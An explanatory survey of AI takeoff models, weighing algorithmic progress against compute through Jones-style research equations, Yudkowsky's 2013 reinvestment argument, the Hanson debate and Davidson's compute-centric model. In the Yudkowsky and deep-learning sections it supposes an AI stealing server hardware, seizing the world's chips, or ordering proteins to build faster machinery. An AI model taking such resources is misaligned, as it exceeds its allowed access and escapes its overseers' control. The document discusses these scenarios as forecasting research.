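# Algorithms or compute: where AI takeoff models locate the growth of AI capability

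## The inputs to AI progress and what a takeoff model can hold fixed

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to ability far beyond it. Researchers disagree about when it begins and ends. In a 2023 report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson measures it from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it could readily automate 100%. Others start it only when AI can do all the work of AI research. Either way, the main question is how long takeoff would last, and serious estimates range from months to decades.

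The case for a short takeoff rests on a feedback loop. AI research is intellectual work, so an AI that is good enough at it can help build a better AI, which can then do more of the research. The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, notes that some version of the loop already runs, since AI companies report that their own models speed up their research. But Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point out that Good's conclusion fails if each improvement is sufficiently harder to find than the last, or if research has to wait for something AI cannot supply. They call acceleration self-sustaining only if AI systems can keep speeding up progress without any growth in inputs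 from outside the loop.

Modellers choose which inputs to leave outside the loop, and many leave out computing power. They ask how far AI could improve itself on existing chips, through better algorithms alone. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson call it a software intelligence explosion if this self-improvement accelerates.

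### What goes into a better AI system

Forethought traces AI progress to more computing power, usually with more data, and to better software. Software here means nearly everything except the hardware. It includes the architecture (the structure of the neural network) and the training algorithm, which adjusts the network's internal numbers until it performs well. It also includes fine-tuning after the main training, the wording of prompts, and "scaffolding", the surrounding programs that let a model use tools or work through a task in steps. GPT-3 was basically GPT-2 with more compute. ChatGPT, by contrast, was GPT-3.5 modified for conversation and given a usable interface, and how much progress that was is hard to quantify.

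Data is hard to classify as either algorithms or compute. Forethought counts techniques for getting high-quality data as software but groups a larger quantity of data with compute. Cunningham and colleagues treat data as a separate input, alongside algorithms and training compute. Anyone who holds everything except algorithms fixed therefore has to decide whether a better dataset counts as an algorithmic gain.

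Compute has at least three uses in AI development, and a shortage for each is a different problem.

Training compute is the number of calculations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Most people mean training compute when they talk about the size of a training run.

AI companies use experiment compute to test research ideas, and they spend more on it than outsiders tend to assume. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, with 9.6% going to the final training runs of released models. They estimate the share at 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, both Chinese companies. The rest went to experiments at various scales, synthetic data, and unreleased models. These are shares of spending. Final runs probably account for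 a larger share of the actual computation, because experiments leave chips idle more often.

Inference compute runs models after training. Companies use it to serve customers, and in a takeoff model it also determines how large the automated workforce can be. Forethought estimated in 2025 that a company with enough compute to train a frontier model could then probably run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, each producing about ten words a second. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on what share of research spending goes to inference compute, though they cite OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months.

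All three uses require chips, which cost money. Developers get more compute by spending more or by waiting for hardware researchers to design better chips. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks these trends, OpenAI has committed to spending roughly $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times its 2025 budget. This spending is part of a loop too, because better AI earns revenue or attracts investors, and the money buys more chips. The loop takes longer than a change to a program because it depends on factories, power supplies and data centres.

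"Fixed compute" is ambiguous because the same chips can often serve more than one purpose. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that a leading company automating its research would use 35% of its compute for experiments, 20% for generating synthetic data, and only 5–10% for running the AI researchers themselves. A modeller can fix the total and let the company move chips among these uses, or fix the amount for each use, and the two choices may give different results.

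### Capability as efficiency times compute

The simplest way to combine algorithms and compute is to multiply them:

C = A × T

C is an index of capability, T is training compute, and A is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves. The product A × T is effective compute, so doubling algorithmic efficiency increases it as much as doubling training compute does.

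Suppose a company has 100 units of training compute and never gets any more, while its researchers double A three times:

| Doublings of A | A | T | C = A × T | Compute needed to match the first model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 2 | 100 | 200 | 50 |
| 2 | 4 | 100 | 400 | 25 |
| 3 | 8 | 100 | 800 | 12.5 |

The last model performs as well as one trained with the old methods on 800 units. It isn't necessarily eight times as clever or useful, since C measures capability by the compute the old methods would have needed to reach it. Cunningham and colleagues also use a looser version in which capability can be any function of the product A × T. This version keeps the same tradeoff between algorithms and chips but doesn't specify how much capability each doubling of the product adds.

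If A doubles every six months, which is Forethought's rough estimate for recent years, the three doublings would take eighteen months. But training compute has also grown, by a factor of four to five a year since 2010 according to figures Cunningham and colleagues cite. At that pace, T would have risen by a factor of 8 to 11 over the same eighteen months, and C by a factor of 64 to 89 instead of 8. On these figures, fixing T leaves out a large part of what has driven AI progress.

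Nobody observes A directly. Researchers usually infer it by attributing to algorithms whatever growth in capability the growth in compute does not explain. Economists estimate the productivity of whole economies in much the same way. Another method is to choose a fixed target and record how the resources needed to reach it fall. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, algorithmic progress cut the time needed to train a model to predict text as well as GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. On average, the training time halved about every nine months.

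Whether algorithmic gains produced most of the progress so far is a separate question from whether they alone could sustain an acceleration in future. Suppose that over some period A grew 8-fold and T grew 64-fold. Algorithms then supplied three of the nine doublings in effective compute. That fraction does not show whether A would keep rising if T stayed at its present level. If a small group of researchers produced those three doublings, a vast automated workforce might produce many more. Equally, algorithms could have supplied most of the past gains and now have little room left to improve. To forecast from past progress, a modeller needs to know how much research each doubling takes.

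### How research raises efficiency

Most takeoff models borrow their account of research from the economist Charles Jones, who proposed it in 1995 to explain growth in whole economies. Tadepalli writes the equation in the form that also serves here, with d for his constant δ:

dA/dt = d × R^λ × A^(1−β)

The left side, dA/dt, is the speed at which algorithmic efficiency rises. R is research input, the amount of useful research work done at a given moment. The constant d converts that work into progress and sets the units.

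The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated effort. Two teams may work on the same idea without knowing it, and a second thousand researchers will probably add less than the first thousand. Economists call this stepping on toes. Doubling the research input R doubles the pace of progress if λ is 1, but raises it by only about 41% if λ is 0.5. In that second case, doubling the pace takes four times the research input.

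The exponent β (beta) represents ideas getting harder to find. Tadepalli gives two examples of gains that researchers can make only once: removing duplicated text from web-scraped training data, and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data. Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives the proportional growth rate, d × R^λ × A^(−β), which falls as A rises. If β is 1 and research input is constant, each doubling of A takes twice as long as the last, so if the first takes a year, the third takes four. If β is 0.5, each doubling takes about 41% longer than the last. Constant research input would keep A growing at a constant rate only if β were 0. Cunningham and colleagues report that steady growth in industries from agriculture to semiconductors has needed an ever larger research effort.

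Modellers agree much less about what belongs in R. Tadepalli includes tasks performed by people or by AI running on inference compute, but leaves out experiment compute. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, multiplies labour and compute together, so more of either always helps. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes a similar arrangement in two earlier models, Davidson's and Epoch's GATE. In both, research input depends on the share of research tasks that AI has automated, the compute for experiments and the compute for running automated researchers. Research input raises software efficiency, which is multiplied by training compute to give effective compute.

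The feedback loop closes when research input, R, depends on A. Human research input grows by hiring. Automated research input can grow on a fixed set of chips, because an algorithm that halves the calculations needed to run a model lets the same chips run twice as many copies. This treats A as a measure of how efficiently models run, although in the capability formula it measures how efficiently they are trained. Forethought expects the two kinds of efficiency to improve at roughly similar rates. If so, each rise in A adds automated researchers but leaves harder problems to solve. Forethought measures the balance between these effects with r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. If r is above 1, a fully automated loop accelerates.

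### Why modellers hold compute fixed

Compute will change, and no modeller in this field claims otherwise. Modellers hold it fixed for three different reasons, and an objection that defeats one reason may not apply to the others.

One argument for holding compute fixed is that it grows slowly. Tadepalli holds physical compute constant because it is unlikely to be part of the feedback loop over the short periods that concern people worried about a software intelligence explosion. A new algorithm can be used as soon as someone has written and tested it, whereas a new chip factory takes years to build. Epoch AI observes that capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year, so a faster build-out would require dramatic economic changes. The argument is weaker over longer periods. The world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, according to an estimate cited by Cunningham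 and colleagues, or roughly 10% in a month and elevenfold in two years. Holding compute fixed is therefore a tolerable approximation for a takeoff lasting a few months but a poor one for a takeoff lasting several years, even if AI itself does nothing to speed up chip production.

Others hold inputs fixed to study one feedback loop at a time. Cunningham and colleagues keep data and training, inference and experiment compute constant in their first models to isolate the effect of algorithmic improvement. They then let AI raise economic output, which pays for more compute and data, and work out how the condition for acceleration changes. Since the first models fix compute only to isolate one loop, the fact that compute will grow is no objection to them, but their results alone are not forecasts.

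The remaining argument is that the fixed-compute result is a lower bound, because more compute could only add to progress. Forethought acknowledges that hardware will probably keep growing after AI can automate AI research, and concludes that an intelligence explosion may be even more likely than its analysis implies. If software progress would accelerate on fixed chips, it should also accelerate with more chips. But a finding that software progress alone would fizzle out implies little about the whole process, which growing compute might still keep going. The bound also requires estimates for a world with fixed compute, and nearly all the historical data on algorithmic progress come from years when compute was growing fast.

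### Four assumptions about algorithmic gains

Whichever reason a modeller has, a prediction of takeoff on fixed compute needs four things to be true of algorithmic gains.

1. *They can be separated from compute.* The formula C = A × T needs an A that has the same value whatever T happens to be. If one technique triples efficiency in a small training run and multiplies it by thirty in a large one, there is no single A to put into the equation. Hans Gundlach and colleagues reported in 2025 that past gains did depend on scale in something like this way.

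2. *They work without larger training runs.* A technique might be easy to write down and still pay off only in models bigger than anyone can afford to train. Epoch AI, in a study of individual algorithms, sorted them into "compute-dependent" and "compute-independent", and took into account whether a technique had appeared only in the largest models. With T fixed, an algorithm that needs a larger T has to wait on the shelf.

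3. *They can be found without more experiments.* Researchers often cannot tell whether an idea works until they have tried it, and trials use chips. A company could have a million automated researchers and no more hardware to test their ideas on than it had before. For progress to accelerate anyway, either careful thinking has to take the place of many trials, or each trial has to become cheaper quickly enough.

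4. *They do not run out too soon.* Some gains have an obvious ceiling. Cunningham and colleagues mention kernels, the low-level programs that carry out calculations on a chip: if a kernel already runs at 50% efficiency, only one more doubling is available. Other algorithms have improved by orders of magnitude and may have a long way to go. Forethought accepts that any fixed amount of hardware must have some highest achievable capability, and that r must fall to zero as software approaches it. What matters for takeoff is the distance. Three more doublings would multiply efficiency by eight, and thirty would multiply it by about a billion.

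## Yudkowsky's returns on cognitive reinvestment (2013)

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion is missing a step. He thought an explosion would "unquestionably" follow once a machine far surpassed humans at every intellectual activity, including machine design. But a better designer keeps the process going only if its improvements are large enough to produce a still better designer. The philosopher David Chalmers later said the key issue is whether a given increase in a system's intelligence brings an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design.

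In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, asked how large the returns on cognitive reinvestment are, meaning how much more capability an AI gains when it uses its intelligence to improve AI. He thought the returns were probably large, but he presented the question as open and argued for his view informally.

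### The multiplication factor k

Yudkowsky explained the question using a number from nuclear physics. In a pile of uranium, a neutron can split an atom, releasing more neutrons that can split more atoms. The multiplication factor k is the average number of new neutrons that one neutron leads to. If k is below 1, the reaction dies down, and if it is above 1, the number of neutrons grows exponentially.

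Enrico Fermi's team started the first self-sustaining reaction in Chicago in December 1942, with k at 1.0006. The neutron count doubled every two minutes, slowly enough for the team to watch it for 28 minutes and then shut it down. Growth was slow because about 0.6% of the neutrons were "delayed", meaning they came from the later breakdown of fission products. Counting only the "prompt" neutrons, which fission releases at once, k was 0.9946, so growth depended on the delayed ones. With a prompt k of 1.0006, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. A doubling takes about 1,155 rounds of multiplication in both cases, but an average round takes 1,200 times longer when growth depends on the delayed neutrons.

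The growth of an AI that reinvests its gains likewise depends on how much each round returns and how long it takes. Yudkowsky compares an investment that returns 100-fold in a year with one that returns 1.001-fold in an hour. If the AI could reinvest at the second rate every hour, it would multiply its stake more than 6,000-fold in a year. Forethought's r is a modern counterpart of k that researchers can try to estimate from data.

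Yudkowsky sketches three scenarios. In the "intelligence fizzle", k is below 1 because each further step in performance takes exponentially more computation than the last. An AI that puts in an amount of work w gets back something like log(w), and if it reinvests that, it gets log(w + log(w)). For w = 1,000, using natural logarithms, the return rises only from 6.908 to 6.915, and further rounds of reinvestment barely raise it. Millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would achieve only a little more than one copy, and faster chips would be so little use that nobody would pay for new factories.

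In the "intelligence combustion", k is slightly above 1. The world economy already behaves this way. People have reinvested their discoveries for many decades, and output has grown roughly exponentially. Any single AI contributes little compared with billions of people, so AI progress depends on the whole economy, which gradually speeds up. Yudkowsky attributes this view, with some hesitation, to the economist Robin Hanson, who had predicted that world output would eventually double in somewhere between a month and a year.

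An intelligence explosion requires a prompt k well above 1. In this scenario, the first AI that can keep improving itself does so using whatever it can get quickly. By the time those improvements run out, it is clever enough to invent a faster way of making hardware. Yudkowsky's example is an AI that designs proteins, orders them from laboratories by email, and uses them to build molecular machinery and then much faster processors.

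### Which hardware the fast scenario includes

Yudkowsky's definition of cognitive reinvestment covers more computing power and faster computers as well as better algorithms. In the fast scenario, the AI may rewrite its own software, or it may buy or steal "orders of magnitude more hardware" on servers that already exist. He excludes only improvements that have to wait for new chip factories. He therefore separates inputs by how long they take to obtain, and groups existing chips with software as fast inputs. In the terms of later models, the world's stock of chips stays roughly fixed during his takeoff, while one AI's share of it may grow enormously.

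Yudkowsky expected algorithms to matter most. An AI could use its computing power to run more minds, larger minds, faster minds or better-designed minds, and he ranked quantity lowest and quality of design highest. He argued that no number of chimpanzees could match one human's intellectual output. He also used chess as an example. An unchanged program needs exponentially more computing power for each equal gain in rating, yet by 2013 a program on an ordinary desktop processor was rated about 500 points above Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997.

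Yet he also thought that hardware and algorithms raise each other's value. A $1 million innovation that makes every process 1% better is a bad purchase for a $10 million company but an excellent one for a $1 billion company. Similarly, a better algorithm is worth more to an AI that runs on more machines. Yudkowsky therefore allows that a design's k might rise from below 1 to above 1 simply because somebody ran it on a hundred thousand times as much hardware. If so, a test on fixed compute could fail to show that a design would explode on a larger cluster.

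### The evidence from human evolution

Yudkowsky's main evidence that the returns are large comes from the evolution of the human brain. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzees', but he doubts that size explains the difference in ability, because natural selection can change an organ's size quickly. If a larger brain had been enough to turn *Australopithecus*, an early relative of modern humans, into a human, that would probably have happened much sooner. He concludes that most of the change was in the brain's algorithms.

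Yudkowsky argues that better cognitive algorithms must have made additional brain tissue more worthwhile. The human brain uses roughly 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets it do the same work on 19%. If extra thinking is worth little, or extra neurons add little thinking, natural selection should favor a smaller brain that uses less energy. Instead, our ancestors' brains grew as their algorithms improved, much as cheaper lighting can lead people to spend more on lighting in total.

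This is decent evidence against the fizzle, at least in the form where every step needs exponentially more hardware, because five million years of large gains took only a fourfold increase in brain size. It's much weaker evidence about algorithms on fixed hardware, because size and design improved together and nobody has a record of either improving alone. Yudkowsky admits that the fossil record is very little evidence of how intelligence changes with size when the algorithms stay the same, and that size is the kind of investment he knows least about. Even his claim that most of the difference was algorithmic is open to dispute, since Beren Millidge notes in *Evidence on recursive self-improvement from current ML* that there are now more arguments for attributing the human advantage mainly to extra hardware.

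Yudkowsky also looks at how long each stage took. Roughly 3.2 million years separate *Australopithecus* from *Homo erectus*, and 1.8 million separate *Homo erectus* from modern humans. If improvements to the brain had become drastically harder to find, the second stage should have taken far longer than the first.

One objection to measuring effort in years is that selection pressure on brains may have been a thousand times stronger in the later period, because early humans competed more with their wits. Yudkowsky agrees that the pressure probably rose, but uses population genetics to limit how far the gain from each mutation can have fallen. A mutation that raises fitness by a fraction s has a chance of about 2s of spreading through the whole population, and takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations to do it, where N is the population size. With an advantage of 3% and 100,000 individuals, the chance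 is 6% and the time is 768 generations. With an advantage of 0.3%, the chance falls to 0.6% and the time rises to about 7,700 generations. Evolution would therefore have nearly stopped if each improvement had brought only a tiny benefit.

But this argument is about fitness, whereas an AI would be reinvesting intelligence. Yudkowsky acknowledges that a small gain in intelligence can produce a large gain in fitness, for example if everyone prefers the cleverest available mate. The record also contains no direct measurement of cognitive ability, so he relies on brain sizes, tools, campfires and signs of language, which look to him like steady or slightly accelerating progress.

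If he is right, natural selection produced steady gains without becoming a cleverer designer as brains improved. Yudkowsky then "folds in" the curve by letting the growing intelligence do the designing. If one unit of design work always adds one unit of intelligence, constant work produces linear growth, and work proportional to intelligence produces exponential growth. If the original curve already bent upwards, the folded version rises even faster. This assumes that engineering an AI gets harder in roughly the way that evolving a brain did. Yudkowsky thinks engineering should be easier because engineers, unlike evolution, can plan ahead, but we can't confirm this from fossils.

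### Hanson on content and architecture

Hanson and Yudkowsky had argued about this on a blog in late 2008, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the exchange ("foom" is slang for a very rapid takeoff). Hanson thought that ability comes mostly from a large stock of accumulated knowledge and methods, and much less from a clever architecture.

Hanson used the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart as a test case. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, years ahead of everyone else. If a few deep insights were enough to start a self-improving loop, this team should have pulled away from the rest of the industry. Instead it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s, and its tools never made it radically productive, even at improving the tools.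 Hanson argued that this happened because useful tools also need "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

If Hanson is right, an AI with a brilliant new architecture still has most of its learning to do, and much of what it needs to know is spread across the economy. That would count against any takeoff model that holds both data and compute fixed. Large language models have since given his view some support, because they learn a great deal from text that people had already written.

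Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop wasn't recursive enough. In his view, a process is more recursive the faster its output becomes an input to it or changes its structure. Engelbart's tools helped his engineers without changing their brains, just as farming, writing and science helped people without changing theirs. An AI, however, could change the system that does its thinking. Hanson answered that he wasn't sure he understood "recursivity" and didn't see why AIs would build on their own successes any better than human teams with tools.

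Yudkowsky later took up a related argument that humans may outdo chimpanzees mainly because language lets knowledge accumulate, a gain that a species can make only once. He grants that this explains part of the gap but argues that communication isn't enough by itself. He thinks chimpanzees would probably never understand linear algebra, even if engineers could transfer skills directly between their brains. Humans may also have made only a small part of the possible gain, since AIs could copy themselves and pass on complete skills. He concedes that growth records can hardly confirm or refute claims about one-off gains.

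The two men also disagreed about what to model. Hanson had worked out how an economy would grow if computers could run copies of human minds, so that buying hardware would immediately add skilled workers. Yudkowsky complained that this left out everything interesting: larger, faster and above all better-designed minds. Hanson replied that models always leave out something important, and that omitting a factor doesn't mean considering it negligible. His model had the advantage of relying on what people already know about human workers, while there was no comparable evidence about better-designed minds.

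### Dividing effort between software and hardware

Yudkowsky's scenario lets an AI improve its code or acquire machines but gives no rule for choosing between them. Benjamin Ross Hoffman, in *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production*, supplied a simple one. He was asking whether an AI would improve itself in isolation or trade with everyone else, and his simplest model sets its intelligence to

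I = ln(S × H)

where S is software and H is hardware. Doubling either one adds the same fixed amount to I, about 0.69, so both have diminishing returns. The AI spends a share x of its effort on better software and the rest on earning money for hardware:

dS/dt = b × I × x

dH/dt = c × I × (1 − x)

The constants b and c are the amounts of software and hardware that a unit of effort yields. A little more effort on software raises I in proportion to b/S, and the same effort on earning money to buy hardware raises it in proportion to c/H. The AI should work on whichever activity has the larger ratio, which lowers that ratio until the two are equal. To keep them equal, S and H must grow by the same percentage, which requires the AI to split its effort equally between software and earning money. Cheaper chips give the AI more hardware for each unit of software but don't change this split.

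Suppose S and H both start at 100, b and c are 1, and the AI has 9,900 units of effort to spend. Its intelligence, I, starts at 9.2. If it works only on software, S reaches 10,000 and I reaches 13.8. If it divides the effort evenly, both inputs reach 5,050 and I reaches 17.1. Neither policy leads to an explosion, because the logarithm makes each added unit of effort raise I by less.

A more general version sets intelligence equal to S^p × H^q, where p and q measure how strongly software and hardware each count. The best share for software becomes p/(p + q). Growth is exponential when p + q is exactly 1, slower than exponential when the sum is below 1, and heads for infinity in a finite time when it is above 1. If p and q are both 0.6, the sum is 1.2, so the intelligence of an AI that improves both inputs explodes. If the AI can't buy more hardware, only the 0.6 for software is left, and its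 intelligence grows in proportion to time raised to the power 1.5, with each doubling taking longer than the last.

Hoffman's equations let the AI buy any amount of hardware immediately, at a price that doesn't rise as it buys more, so they include no delay comparable to the delayed neutrons in a fission reaction. Real purchases on that scale would soon be limited by the world's chip supply. Hoffman concluded that an AI that gets half its growth by selling its services depends on the wider economy, which weakens the case for a single project racing ahead.

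### Objections from deep learning

Yudkowsky wrote just as deep learning, the training of large neural networks on large amounts of data, was coming to dominate the field. Nearly a decade later, Millidge asked what deep learning implied about k. By then, researchers had established scaling laws, formulas that relate a model's prediction error to its training compute and data. These are power laws with steeply diminishing returns. For example, if error were proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, halving the error would take about a million times as much compute. Millidge infers that k is below 1 for compute and data, so scaling up existing models is unlikely to cause a rapid takeoff by itself.

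Millidge himself points out a weak link in the inference. An AI reinvests what lower prediction error lets it do, such as earn money for chips or carry out research, rather than the lower error itself, and a small drop in error might make it much more useful. Scaling laws also hold the algorithms constant, so they don't measure the return on improving them. Millidge considered that return the least understood part of the question. When he wrote, researchers had tried to automate the design of networks and training methods, but no automatically designed method had come into wide use. AI models now help with the research, so there is more to measure.

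Other sceptics doubt that an AI could gain much by rewriting its code. Most of a neural network's ability lies in billions of learned numbers that nobody can read like a program, whereas self-improvement was first pictured as a program reading its own source and finding its mistakes. The AI could still improve the code that sets the architecture and training procedure, but the sceptics doubt that large gains remain there. A new procedure also helps only after somebody trains a new model with it, which costs millions of dollars or more. In Yudkowsky's terms, the return is then delayed, not prompt as it first seemed.

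*Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* quantifies that delay. It estimates that training a human-level AI would take between 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP, and that each further level of capability would take about ten times more. The world then had fewer than a million high-end AI chips, which together could perform about 10^26 FLOP a day. An AI that had seized all of them would need more than a week to reach the next level at the upper estimate, but only a few hours at the lower one. The stock of chips has since grown several-fold each year, so the delay would be shorter now, though an AI would still be very unlikely to control all of them.

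The same essay argues against the idea of buying or stealing hardware. An AI that already needed one of the world's largest supercomputers for its training can't move to one thousands of times larger, because none exists. Yudkowsky had partly anticipated this objection, and his answer relies almost entirely on software. He couldn't rule out that the first capable AI would run on huge amounts of hardware from the start, but such an AI would presumably have inefficient algorithms, and so more to gain from better ones.

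Believers in a fast takeoff can also reply more generally that a series of improvements can carry AI a long way even if it eventually stops. Fermi's pile behaved like this before it became self-sustaining. Each time the team drew out the control rod a little, the neutron count rose and then levelled off at a higher value. With k constant at 0.9, one initial unit of improvement leads to ten units in total, and at 0.99 to a hundred. If a unit is one doubling of efficiency, ten units make AI about a thousand times as efficient. A sceptic who shows that k is below 1 has therefore ruled out endless acceleration but not a very large jump. The size of the jump depends on how close k is to 1, which the scaling laws don't show for algorithms.

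### A brain-like learning algorithm

A minority of AI safety researchers expect a sudden takeoff that needs no feedback loop. They think that large language models will never reach superhuman ability in all areas, and that somebody will find a different learning algorithm, closer to the brain's. Their main evidence is the human brain. Its basic design must be simple enough to fit in the genome, and people invented farming, science and rockets without any change to that design.

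In the boldest version of this argument, from 2025, a single consumer graphics card could train and run an AI of human ability. Once the new method did anything impressive, reaching an AI far better than people at nearly everything would take at most about 30 person-years of research and about two years. The gap would be this short because language models get useful abilities early by imitating human text, whereas a brain-like system would have to work out language and reasoning largely for itself, so any serious obstacle would hold it back before it looked impressive. The usual analogy is AlphaZero, which learned Go by playing against itself, because reaching the level of a skilled human took a lot of work and going beyond it took little more.

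On this account, the gain comes from one large rise in algorithmic efficiency, applied to chips companies already bought for other purposes. The gain wouldn't depend on whether k was above 1. A shortage of compute for experiments wouldn't stop the discovery either, because researchers could test the idea on small models.

The hardware claim is the easiest to check. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* estimates that the brain stores about 10 terabytes, while a high-end graphics processor stores about 100 gigabytes. It also estimates that a human upbringing is equivalent to 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP. At 10^15 operations a second, a processor would need more than 30 years to reach the lower figure. Proponents answer that the brain does far less useful computation than a count of its connections suggests, but nobody can demonstrate that without knowing the algorithm.

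The essay also argues that a radically better algorithm is unlikely to exist, because evolution arrived at similar solutions in several distant lineages and AI researchers have since rediscovered them as neural networks. It rejects the analogy to AlphaZero because Go is so simple that a small network can predict everything in it, and AlphaZero still needed far more games than any human plays in a lifetime. Other critics point out that several recent alternatives to the transformer, the architecture behind current language models, match it but don't clearly surpass it. They conclude that most gains come from scale, but it is equally possible that all these designs share a limit that a more different one would escape.

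Critics also question who would make the discovery. Proponents expect people to make it, using language models as tools about as useful as a search engine. If language models did most of the research instead, the jump would be part of the feedback loop, and its timing would depend on how much compute companies could give the models.

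## Davidson's compute-centric model (2023): software, chips and spending together

Yudkowsky argued that the returns on cognitive reinvestment were large, but he didn't try to turn them into a forecast. Davidson did ten years later, in his report for Open Philanthropy. In his model, people and AI systems improve both software and chips, and a growing economy pays for more of each. No form of compute stays fixed, so the model is a useful comparison for models that leave hardware out of the feedback loop.

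### Why forecasters came to count compute

In 2019 Richard Sutton, a pioneer of training AI by trial and reward, published a short essay called *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that over seventy years of AI research, programs built on researchers' own knowledge of a subject had repeatedly lost to general methods that could use more computation. Chess programs that searched enormous numbers of moves beat programs written around human strategy. Much the same happened in Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Sutton still thought algorithms mattered. He valued search and learning, which are themselves algorithms, because they keep improving as computers get faster.

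In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published the scaling laws for language models that Millidge used to argue against a rapid takeoff. These laws are also useful for forecasting, because if compute predicts performance reliably, a forecaster can estimate how much compute an AI of human ability would need and when somebody could afford it. Ajeya Cotra took this approach in Bio Anchors, a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, using the human brain and evolution to estimate the amount. She projected steady trends in chip prices and algorithms. Davidson kept her starting point but replaced the steady trends with research that speeds up as people invest more in it and as AI takes over some of the work.

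### The distance from 20% to 100% of tasks

Davidson assumes that, with 2020 algorithms, some amount of compute would have been enough to train an AI that could do all cognitive tasks. His median guess was 10^36 FLOP, about 300 billion times the largest training run he mentions. He treats every algorithmic improvement as a multiplier on physical compute, so his model depends on keeping A and T separate in C = A × T.

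He then estimates the requirement for an AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from handing the tasks to the AI and could reorganise their work within a year. His best guess is 10^32 FLOP, ten thousand times less. Takeoff lasts until developers have crossed this gap and have enough chips to run the resulting AI in place of people.

Davidson acknowledges that the evidence for the size of the gap is thin. GPT-3 took about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and he guesses that two more steps of that size might be enough to cross the gap, which would make it about 90,000-fold. Brain sizes suggest a smaller gap. A 10% larger brain goes with about five extra IQ points, so a brain ten times larger might gain 120 points if the relationship held that far, and a model ten times larger might need 100 times the training compute.

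But the comparison with brains treats intelligence as a single scale, and AI is much better at some tasks than others. It might automate a fifth of the world's cognitive work long before it could do the rest. The gap could also be small, because jobs are hard to automate in pieces, so an AI that companies could easily use for 20% of tasks may already be close to doing them all. Davidson thought any gap from tenfold to a hundred-million-fold was plausible.

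### Where the growth in effective compute comes from

A developer crosses the gap by increasing the effective compute in its largest training run:

effective compute = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

Davidson splits the spending into the world's total spending on AI chips and the fraction of those chips used in one training run. When quantities multiply, their continuously compounded growth rates add, so each source's growth rate is its contribution to the total growth rate.

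Davidson's projections apply after "wake up", when investors and governments recognise how much AI could be worth. He assumed this would happen when AI could readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* notes that the investment boom was still speculation when Davidson released the report in January 2023. The rates below are Davidson's and cover human investment only, and the shares are calculated from them.

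| Source of growth | Growth rate per year | Share at first | Share once one run uses as many chips as it can |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better software | 31% | 21% | 41% |
| More FLOP per dollar | 22% | 15% | 29% |
| More world spending on AI chips | 22% | 15% | 29% |
| Larger fraction of chips in one run | 72% | 49% | 0% |

A continuous rate of 72% means roughly a doubling every year. Davidson also describes the fraction as tripling annually, but doubling fits his totals better. He expected effective compute to grow about fivefold a year at first and then about 2.5-fold.

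Almost half of the early growth therefore comes from moving existing chips into one training run. This growth ends once a single run uses all the chips. Davidson estimated that by 2030 the fraction of chips in one run could grow only another 10-fold to 100-fold. If the whole gap is also about that size, a developer could cross most of it by concentrating existing chips, without a new algorithm or a new factory. Many of his fastest takeoffs happen this way.

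Davidson estimated the returns on past research spending for software and chips. Each doubling of cumulative spending had produced roughly 1.25 doublings of software efficiency and roughly five doublings of FLOP per dollar. Chip research looks far more productive on this measure, but its cumulative spending was growing by only about 5% a year. Even if annual spending began to grow at 17%, as he expected, the cumulative total would take around eight years to reach a growth rate of 10%. Less had been spent on software research, so new money would increase its cumulative total faster.

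Software provides only a fifth of the early growth in the table, but Davidson thought software progress would more likely than not accelerate by itself once AI could do all the research. The table covers human researchers, whose numbers grow slowly. His judgment about acceleration concerns an AI workforce that grows with each software improvement, so the relevant number is the return of 1.25, an early estimate of r.

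### How partial automation feeds back

In this model, AI begins to speed up its own development well before it can do every task. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, the mathematical account of the model, sets out three equations of the same form, one each for goods and services, hardware research and software research. Each equation combines many tasks, and extra work on one only partly makes up for a shortage on another.

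Suppose AI takes over a share x of the tasks in a research field. The human researchers move to the remaining tasks and can give each of them 1/(1−x) times as much work. If AI merely matches that rate on its own tasks, total research output rises by the same factor. If AI does far more, output rises further, up to a limit that depends on how easily the tasks substitute for one another. In symbols, with a for AI work per automated task and h for human work per remaining task, output is

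Y = [x × a^ρ + (1−x) × h^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Davidson's best guess for ρ is −0.5, which gives an elasticity of substitution of about 0.67. As a grows without limit, a^ρ shrinks to zero and only the human term remains. Since h has risen to 1/(1−x), output approaches 1/(1−x)^3.

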